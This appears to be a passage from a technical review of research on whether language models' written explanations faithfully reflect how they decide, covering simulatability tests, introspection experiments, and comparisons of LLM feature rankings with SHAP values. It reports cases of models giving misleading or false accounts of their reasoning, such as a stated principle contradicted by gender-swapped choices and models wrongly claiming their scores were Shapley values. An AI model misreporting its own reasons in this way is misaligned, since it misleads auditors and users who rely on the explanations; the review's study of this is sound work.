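If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A value of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanations, and a negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

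### Eighteen models on seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets are standard tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should spare. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a similar case. In the six tables, the similar case was a real row that differed from the one in the question in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers, and the researchers averaged their accuracy.

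Every model's explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 0.110 to 0.365. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.110 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.356 | 7.4% |
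| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 0.175 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.349 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 0.328 | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.347 | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 0.268 | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.284 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.308 | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.284 | 7.8% |

The smallest models wrote the least useful explanations, but above a fairly small size, larger models did no better. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain, 0.365, though it is far smaller than the leading commercial models. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but did not help GPT-5.2.

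The gain varied widely between datasets. It was 0.428 on the diabetes data and only 0.060 on Moral Machines, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made the observers' predictions clearly worse (−0.304). A lender could not assume that a model with a good average across datasets also explains its loan decisions well.

Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a new answer whenever the case changed. When the model's answer had stayed the same, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Its overall accuracy rose by 10.9 points. If the model's answer stayed the same in about 63% of pairs, the drop in these errors would account for the entire gain, and the explanations would not have helped this observer spot real changes. The two strongest observers made fewer of these errors even without explanations,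 and they gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three.

Randomness in the models' answers also limits the gain. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum gain by sampling many answers and assuming an observer who always knows the most likely one. The maximum was 0.778 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.910 for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the measured gains, so most of the remaining errors have another cause.

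### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened with about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated principle was that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

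The definition doesn't require the observers to have predicted correctly before reading the explanation, so some of these cases may be hard to predict anyway. Still, an auditor who relied on GPT-5.2's stated principle would have expected the wrong decision.

To find which features went with misleading explanations, the researchers divided the rate of misleading explanations when a feature differs between the two cases by the rate when it doesn't. This ratio, the relative risk, is 1 if the feature makes no difference. On the income data, it was 1.60 for education and 1.29 for occupation in the paper's chart, but about 1.4 and 1.25 in the accompanying discussion. It was about 1 for race, sex and age. On the breast cancer data, it was 1.83 for radiation therapy but close to 1 for the degree of malignancy, which had the most influence on the models' answers.

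Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting the relevant considerations into words, and are not hiding social bias. That seems reasonable for these datasets, but a relative risk near 1 for sex could also mean that changing the sex rarely changed the answer, so there was little bias to hide. Explanations can omit such bias, as in Matton and colleagues' nurse example, where gender drove the choice but the explanations never mentioned it.

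### Explanations borrowed from another model

An explanation might help an observer predict a model's answers without containing any self-knowledge. If a model predicts heart disease in a patient with chest pain, any competent model could give a sensible reason for that answer, and the reason might help the observer predict the first model's next answer.

Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider can't infer, its own explanations should help more than the replacements in predicting what it does.

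| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 0.030 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.043 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.023 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 0.027 |

Models' own explanations did better than outside guesses in every model family, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. But the difference is only 5% to 12% of the total gain, so an outside guess provides most of the benefit. A positive simulatability gain alone is therefore weak evidence for an auditor that a model has reported its own reasons.

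The small advantage doesn't necessarily come from introspection either. Some models might draw on hidden reasoning text when they write the explanation, although this can't explain the advantage for Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text. Each model may also have stable opinions about a subject. In one staff-turnover case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 stressed short tenure while Claude cited a mix of low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee's tenure and education were increased, the models gave different answers, and observers predicted each answer correctly only when they saw that model's own explanation. GPT-5.2 could have written its explanation because it generally treats tenure as important, without any access to how it reached this answer.

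### Rationales compared with importance scores

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applies the same kind of test to both importance scores and written rationales. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A separate program changed parts of each passage, measured the effect on the answer, and ranked sentences or words by importance. A fixed template put the top-ranked item into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5 mini then predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

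| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A sentence chosen by its importance score helped predict the model's answers far more than a rationale written after the answer. Rewriting the evidence in fluent prose worked much less well than quoting the sentence in a stiff template. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but largely because it contained general information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on average for the other two models' answers.

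These results are a reason for caution about selectors that give the score before the reason, as GPT-4 did in LLM-Select's printed examples. But they don't transfer directly, because a feature name such as "missed payments" means more on its own than a single word from a passage, and the three models are small and old. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 family, where explanations addressed to the user helped more than the reasoning text. The reasoning text was about five times as long, which may have made its useful parts harder to find.

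### Weights that the researchers chose

In all these experiments, nobody knows the model's true reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by putting the reasons into the model themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each decision-maker received five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100 and always chose the option $o$ with the higher weighted sum:

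$$\max_{o\in\{a,b\}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two condos that differ only in ceiling height, which he weights at 60, and floor area, which he weights at −40. The first condo has values of 0.5 and 0.9 on a common scale, so it scores 30 − 36 = −6. The second has values of 0.4 and 0.2 and scores 24 − 8 = 16, so Macbeth chooses it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 such choices, 50 per decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

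They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was actually applying. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Separately, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute, in new conversations that did not include its earlier choices. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones.

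| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, without fine-tuning on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Random weights rule out common sense as an explanation, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The base models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The further training used the weights of half the decision-makers, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The effect of the training also carried over to choices for new characters, where the models relied on their own assumptions about what the character would want. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

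At a correlation of 0.5, the reported weights account for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights the model uses. After training, they account for a little over half. A lender who read such a report would often be wrong about which of two attributes had the larger weight.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider these controls strong but set a stricter standard for introspection. They require a model to have information about its internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and to represent those states as its own. A rule that prints a warning whenever some internal value exceeds a threshold would be accurate without representing that value as its own state.

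That second condition hardly matters to the lender, because an accurate report of the weights is useful whatever produced it. The source of the knowledge matters when nobody can check the report against the model's behaviour. Readers then have to decide whether accuracy on the checkable questions carries over to the rest.

### Evidence from newer models

Plunkett and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2024. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked newer models about behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising responses to real user prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of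 30.

Karvonen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the same transcript. Neither clearly surpassed it, so even after training on tens of thousands of examples, there was no sign that the models could predict their own behaviour better than a capable outside model could.

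Karvonen and colleagues reached the same conclusion through a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two models, then repeated the experiment with data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This conflicts with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Karvonen and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions about odd behaviour from models trained to make them, while Mayne and colleagues compared explanations of ordinary classifications without such training. Karvonen and colleagues also point to a study by Belinda Li and colleagues that did find self-knowledge in the same two models on a narrower task. Any advantage from self-knowledge seems small and dependent on the set-up.

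Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects of prompt edits and were often wrong. For an audit, it is probably safer to ask a model whether one particular change would alter its score, then make the change to check its answer.

### Pooling reasons from many comparisons

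A single rationale may be noisy even if the model's reasons follow a pattern. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) collects reasons from many comparisons and fits a statistical model to them. A language model compares two texts at a time and notes how they differ and which is stronger in each respect. A second step groups similar phrases into shared features, such as fluency or years of experience.

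Each text $i$ has an unknown score $S_{i,k}$ on feature $k$. For a pair $p$, let $\Delta_{p,k}$ be the first text's score minus the second's. The chance that the language model cites the feature at all is

$$P(\text{cited})=\sigma\bigl(f(\Delta_{p,k})+\gamma_k\bigr),\qquad f(\Delta)=\log(2\cosh\Delta)$$

and, if it does, the chance that it favours the first text is $\sigma(\Delta_{p,k}+\beta)$. Here $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. The constant $\gamma_k$ captures how readily the model cites feature $k$ in general, and $\beta$ captures a preference for whichever text comes first. Because $f$ grows with the size of the gap in either direction, silence about a feature is evidence that the two texts are similar in that respect.

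With $\gamma_k=-1$ and $\beta=0$, a gap of 1 gives a 53% chance that the model cites the feature and a 73% chance that it then names the stronger text. A gap of 3 raises these to 88% and 95%. One comparison could easily be wrong about the smaller gap, but dozens can reveal that gap.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters that they had built to contain 16 known features. The method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4, given all the letters in one prompt, recovered 13. The method cost $3.45 and the single prompt cost $0.26.

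Their appendix adapts the method to audit a language model's own decisions. Four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged which of two student essays was better and then cited the qualities in which the winner was ahead. There were 2,000 comparisons for each of two sets of 100 essays. The chance that the first essay wins now depends on the sum of all the gaps:

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_k\Delta_{p,k}+\beta\Bigr)$$

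The model cites a quality more often when the winning essay is further ahead on it. The spread of the essays' scores on a quality is then used to estimate how much it matters to the judge. The four judges largely agreed on which qualities mattered, such as organisation and control of the thesis, but agreed less on how much each one mattered. Their total scores correlated with human grades at 0.89 to 0.92 on one set and 0.77 to 0.86 on the other.

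These correlations show that the verdicts were sensible, but not that the reasons were faithful. A more relevant check compares the model with a simpler one in which each judge cites each quality at a fixed rate, out of habit. On comparisons held out from fitting, using the estimated gaps to predict citations gave 3% to 23% less squared error than the simpler model. So the cited reasons depended on the essays, but much of what the judges cited was habit or noise.

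Even a larger improvement would not have shown that the reasons caused the verdicts. The judges gave their verdicts before their reasons, and nobody altered an essay to see whether the verdict changed. A judge that preferred longer essays and then praised the winner's other strengths could produce a similar pattern, since good organisation and length often go together. Pooling is therefore best for showing what a judge habitually cites and for finding candidates to test by changing the input.

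### Are these explanations testable at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves, because the models' answers vary randomly, are sensitive to wording and can draw on stored knowledge. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that artificial inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit.

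Better experiments can account for random variation and sensitivity to wording. Karvonen and colleagues draw 30 responses to every version of a prompt in their evaluation data and filter out behaviour that shifts with minor rephrasing. Mayne and colleagues estimate how far randomness limits the possible gain. They also test three wordings of the prompt for Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, and the normalised gain stays between 0.263 and 0.299. They use real rows, which avoids many problems with artificial inputs, such as patients with medically impossible combinations of traits.

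The model's stored knowledge is the most serious problem for deletion tests. Prediction tests largely avoid it because they measure only whether the explanation helps predict the model's other answers, wherever those answers come from. Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote because they consider it derived from faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't argue against it in detail.

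A good objection to this test is that an explanation can predict decisions well and still give the wrong reason. For example, a model might judge borrowers by take-home pay but write that it relied on income. The two nearly always move together, so an observer who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. Real rows preserve this correlation, so only an unusual borrower, with a high income and low take-home pay, would expose the error. It therefore makes sense to use real rows to measure how useful the explanation is, and deliberate changes to find out which of two related features matters.

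Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people act well. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so by their argument some test of faithfulness is still necessary, even if it is imperfect.

### From single decisions to feature rankings

None of these studies tested a selector that ranks features for another model. Mayne and colleagues asked about one patient or employee at a time, and Arnaudo and colleagues asked about pairs of texts. The weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment look most like importance scores, but they describe how a model makes its own choices. A selector's score of 0.9 for missed payments, by contrast, is a judgment about how useful that column will be to a classifier not yet trained.

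The prediction test would need some changes to work here. Two borrowers are similar if their records differ in only one or two places, but the similarity of feature names can't be measured by counting differences. The lender could instead vary the feature's description, as before, or change the outcome from default to early repayment. Because the selector returns a number, the lender would also measure how far the observer's guesses are from the actual scores.

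Suppose the average error of those guesses is 0.20 without the rationale and 0.14 with it, a 30% reduction. The lender should then repeat the test with a rationale from a different model that gave missed payments the same score. If the average error again falls to 0.14, the original rationale probably contains general knowledge about credit and little that is specific to the selector.

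## Comparing the stated reasons with the trained classifier

A selector usually writes its rationale before anyone trains the classifier. The rationale can therefore explain why the lender should include a feature, but not how the trained classifier uses it. Even in LLM-Seq, the selector receives only each subset's performance, not the classifier's feature weights.

Suppose the selector recommends take-home pay because borrowers pay their instalments out of it. In the lender's records, income correlates with default at −0.30, take-home pay with default at −0.28, and the two features with each other at 0.95. The table shows the weights that three linear models give the two features, with all variables on a common scale. Each model minimises half the mean squared error. The LASSO adds a penalty with $\alpha=0.1$, and ridge regression adds half the sum of the squared weights.

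| Model | Weight on income | Weight on take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| LASSO | −0.20 | 0 |
| Ridge regression | −0.11 | −0.09 |

In the LASSO, a weight of −0.20 on income accounts for −0.19 of take-home pay's correlation with default (0.95 × −0.20). The remaining −0.09 is smaller in magnitude than the penalty of 0.1, so take-home pay gets no weight. Without a penalty, it gets a small positive weight, so at a given income the model predicts slightly higher risk for people with higher take-home pay. *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (2026) notes that linear models in general redistribute weight among correlated features, so a feature's own correlation with the outcome may differ in sign from its learned effect. The rationale about instalments is equally sensible in all three cases, but only ridge regression uses take-home pay in the way the rationale suggests.

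Tree-based classifiers also divide the credit unevenly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) analyses gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In the paper's idealised model of two equally informative features with correlation $\rho$, the feature that the first tree happens to use ends up with $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. At a correlation of 0.95, the ratio is about ten to one. In a random forest, which grows its trees independently, the ratio approaches one as the number of trees increases.

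### Three ways to measure agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then for $n$ features without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose the selector and a trained classifier rank the lender's five features as follows. The last column gives the average absolute SHAP value, in percentage points of predicted risk.

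| Feature | Selector's rank | Classifier's rank | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Income | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Take-home pay | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Years in job | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Weekday | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five features make ten pairs. The two rankings order three of them differently: missed payments and income, take-home pay and years in job, and take-home pay and the weekday. Kendall's tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Spearman's correlation for the same rankings is 0.6, so one can't compare a tau from one study directly with a Spearman correlation from another. With so few features, a tau this high could easily arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 29 give a tau of at least 0.4, so a random ranking would reach that level about a quarter of the time.

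Neither measure covers the direction of a feature's effect. To find it, the lender can correlate a feature's values with its SHAP values across borrowers. A negative correlation for income means higher incomes lower the predicted risk. The lender then counts the features for which the selector's rationale gives the same direction.

A third test retrains the classifier without the feature and measures how much accuracy falls. This test is easy to misread when features overlap. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 with all five features, 0.80 without take-home pay and 0.79 without income, but 0.72 without both. Removing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters much, because each can replace the other. Retraining also produces a new classifier, so it shows how well the lender could predict without the feature, whereas permutation importance measures how much the existing classifier relies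 on it.

The baselines that Jeong and colleagues ran for LLM-Select suggest that removing features can be a poor guide to their importance in practice. Their forward selection adds the feature that most improves cross-validated performance, and their backward selection removes the feature whose loss reduces it least. On the YouTube data, the area under the performance curve was 0.818 for forward selection, 0.663 for backward selection and 0.695 for random choice. Backward selection did worse than random on four of the 14 datasets. Overlapping features may be one reason, since the first removals barely reduce performance, whichever features are removed.

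### LLM-Select's scores and six measures of importance

Jeong and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare the scores from LLM-Score with six standard measures. Two of these involve a trained model: SHAP values for XGBoost, and permutation importance for a logistic or linear regression, averaged over 30 shuffles per feature. The other four are computed directly from the data: mutual information, the Pearson and Spearman correlations with the outcome, and the Fisher score, which compares how far apart the classes are on a feature with how much the feature varies within each class.

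The correlations generally rose with language model size, but the scores did not consistently match any one of the six measures, not even those that look at features singly, although each prompt names only one feature. All the correlations were low for the Llama-2 models, though scores from the 70- and 13-billion-parameter versions were slightly closer to SHAP and permutation importance than to the other measures. When the researchers asked these two models what their scores meant, both answered that they were Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP. That cannot be true, because the prompt contained no data and no other features, and both models withdrew the answer when challenged.

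The scores also depend on the scale in the prompt. Asking for scores from 0 to 10 or from 8 to 24 instead of 0 to 1 changed the order of the features, though less so for larger models. A ranking that changes with the scale can't agree perfectly with any outside measure. The comparison used only the scores, so we can't tell from it whether the accompanying reasons described what XGBoost or the regression did.

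### Stated effects and measured effects

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small open models act as classifiers themselves. The models predicted bankruptcy among Polish companies, loan repayment, and the expiry of financial licences in Hong Kong. Each model received the features of one case at a time, without examples, and returned a probability. The researchers then made two comparisons to answer different questions.

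The first tests whether a model correctly describes its own use of a feature. In a separate prompt, the researchers named one feature and asked the model whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answer with the direction of the SHAP values for the model's own predictions, counting a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. They asked once for the label alone and once for the label with a brief explanation. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the SHAP direction, averaged over the three tasks.

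| Model | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so two of the models did worse than chance without an explanation and one still did with it. Across all 188 answers, matches rose from 69 to 78 when the prompt asked for an explanation. AlMarri and colleagues describe the improvement as moderate but consistent, though it is less consistent within the tasks, where seven of the twelve combinations of model and task improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. The prompt put the label before the explanation, so the written reason could not have helped to produce the label.

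The wording of the question may account for some of the disagreement. The question was about a feature's impact on the classification task, and a model could answer correctly about companies in general even if the feature had the opposite effect in its own predictions. "Positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, a positive effect of profit could mean a higher probability of bankruptcy, which was the positive class, or better prospects for the company. In the loan task, the positive class was repayment, so the two meanings usually agree. Agreement was highest in that task, at 52% with an explanation, compared with 36% for bankruptcy and 40% for licences. AlMarri and colleagues give a related explanation, that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names shape the answers.

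The second comparison compares the SHAP values of the language models with those of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting classifier trained on the data. It does not use the stated effects.

| Task | Average Kendall's tau | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 0.042 | 55.0% |
| Loan repayment | 0.148 | 60.4% |
| Licence expiry | −0.186 | 58.3% |

The rankings were almost unrelated, and the directions matched only slightly more often than chance. But these language models were poor classifiers, with average AUCs from 0.526 to 0.637, and two of them did worse than guessing on the licence task. Models that predict this badly have presumably not found the patterns that LightGBM uses. A language model that learns from the data may agree more closely with a trained classifier. *TabSHAP* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of about 0.65 between the rankings of a fine-tuned language model and XGBoost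 on the Adult income data, with the language model giving more importance to features such as occupation and education.

The SHAP values are rough estimates. To limit the number of calls, AlMarri and colleagues used 250 cases per task, four random orders of the features and five typical cases as background, which still took about 110,000 calls for each model and task. They acknowledge that a different background or more orders could change the values.

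The most useful comparison for the lender would be between the effects the language model states and the directions of those effects in LightGBM. AlMarri and colleagues don't report this comparison or any check of the explanations themselves. Readers can't infer the result from their two comparisons, because a language model might misdescribe its own predictions and still be right about the trained classifier.

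### A ranking of clinical variables

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to feature selection, because its language model ranked features directly. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 1,016 intensive care patients with a spontaneous brain haemorrhage, using 18 variables from admission to predict death in hospital. They tested it on another 435 patients, 86 of whom died, and gave the same variables to GPT-5.3 Instant under four kinds of prompt. They also asked GPT-5.3 to rank the variables and weight them from 1 to 10, and compared its ranking with the average absolute SHAP values from XGBoost.

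| Prompt | Spearman correlation with SHAP ranking | p-value | AUC of GPT-5.3's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.369 | 0.13 | 0.874 |
| Examples | 0.474 | 0.049 | 0.861 |
| Examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.347 | 0.15 | 0.864 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.319 | 0.19 | 0.868 |

XGBoost's AUC was 0.913. All four correlations are positive, but 18 variables are too few to measure them well. A rough 95% interval for the highest one is 0.01 to 0.77, and its p-value of 0.049 would not be significant after correcting for the four prompts tested. The prompt whose ranking best matched XGBoost's also produced the least accurate predictions, although the differences in AUC are small. Its examples were all patients who had died, which makes its results harder to interpret. The researchers asked for each ranking only once, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from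 variation between runs.

GPT-5.3 and XGBoost disagreed most clearly about the motor score of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness by how well a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves. GPT-5.3 consistently ranked the motor score among the more important variables, while in XGBoost it was among the least important. XGBoost relied most on the eye-opening score, the pupils' response to light, and whether the patient was receiving drugs to raise blood pressure.

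Kuo and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 ranks variables by general clinical plausibility, whereas SHAP reflects what predicted death in this dataset. Their explanation fits the result, but GPT-5.3 may still have been right about the motor score. Patients who can't open their eyes often can't move on command either, so XGBoost may have got most of the same information from the eye-opening score, much as the LASSO got it from income. Retraining XGBoost without the eye-opening score would test this. If the motor score then rose to near the top, GPT-5.3 would have been right that it helps predict death and wrong only about how much the original classifier used it.

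### SHAP as a reference

All of these comparisons use one classifier's SHAP values as the standard. A low correlation is evidence against the selector only if another equally good classifier would rank the features similarly.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, tests this on data where the right answer is known. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. Because the formula is linear, a feature's true average absolute SHAP value is the size of its weight times its average distance from the mean. For example, the number of credit inquiries has a weight of −15 and an average distance of 2.5, so its value is 37.5.

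| Model | Inquiries | Length of history | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

For independent features, SHAP rankings look fairly dependable in this table. All five models agree on the top two features, and the only change in order is between utilisation and delinquencies, whose true values are nearly equal. The SHAP values vary, from 27.7 to 35.4 for length of history. Li nevertheless concludes that no single explanation can be relied on, because the values and even the order differ between accurate models.

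Correlated features are a bigger problem. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful to every model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose one classifier relies more on income and another, equally good, relies more on take-home pay. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both classifiers, so it will be wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in the proof language Lean.

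They describe a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrains it 20 times with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the ratio first in the others. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measured how closely classifiers agree by comparing their SHAP rankings of 47 features over 190 pairs of random seeds. For the top five features, the overlap (shared features divided by all features listed) was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for a simple neural network. Between different kinds of model, the average overlap was 0.44, or about three shared features out of five. It would be unreasonable to expect a language model that never saw the data to match a classifier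 more closely than other trained classifiers do.

Even with a single classifier, the result depends on the explanation method. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) applied SHAP and LIME to the same credit-risk model. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for similar cases. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but two random sets of ten from the 17 available would share about six on average. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.43 and not statistically significant.

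Pratama and Tseng also treat it as a sign of instability that income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases. This seems mistaken. If higher income lowers the risk, income should reduce the prediction for people who earn more than average and raise it for those who earn less, so even a perfectly consistent effect should produce a nearly even split. AlMarri and colleagues avoid this problem by correlating the feature's values with its SHAP values.

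Caraker and colleagues address this by training many classifiers with different seeds and averaging their SHAP values, so that equally useful correlated features tie. In the lender's example, suppose a second classifier reverses the roles of income and take-home pay, so that take-home pay has an average SHAP value of 8 and income has 0. Kendall's tau between the selector's ranking and this classifier's is only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the first. Averaged over the two classifiers, missed payments score 6, income and take-home pay 4 each, years in job 2 and the weekday 1. The selector's ranking agrees with this averaged ranking on all nine pairs that aren't tied. Its agreement with each single classifier was lower only because each relied arbitrarily on one of two similar features.

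The number of classifiers needed depends on how large the average gap $\Delta$ between two features is and how much that gap varies from one training run to the next, with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$M_{\min}=\left\lceil 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right\rceil$$

If the gap averages 2 points with a standard deviation of 4, the lender needs 11 classifiers for about a 95% chance of getting the order right. If the true gap is zero, no number of classifiers is enough, and the lender should report a tie.

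### Reasons written after training

The lender could also train the classifier first, then have a language model write the reasons from the classifier's SHAP values. These reasons could describe how the classifier uses each feature, but they may still be wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters the four strongest influences on a credit decision, with their signs. In the one case they describe, the model said three factors raised the risk when, according to the numbers it was given, they lowered it.

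A single case from a very small model is weak evidence, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found similar errors on a larger scale. The two smallest models it tested gave the right direction for only 71% to 76% of the SHAP values they received. More expensive models did better. Models did worst on the German credit data, because three feature values that sound bad for a borrower lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. These accounted for 43% of the errors in direction on that dataset. GPT-4o mini also put checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP rank. A language model's general associations about credit can thus override the SHAP values in its prompt.

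### A model trained to give an account that adds up

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, train a small language model to produce an estimate together with a breakdown that anyone can check. They begin with an ordinary statistical model and split each of its estimates into parts:

$$\text{estimate}=m+\sum_j c_j+\sum_{j<k}c_{jk}+r$$

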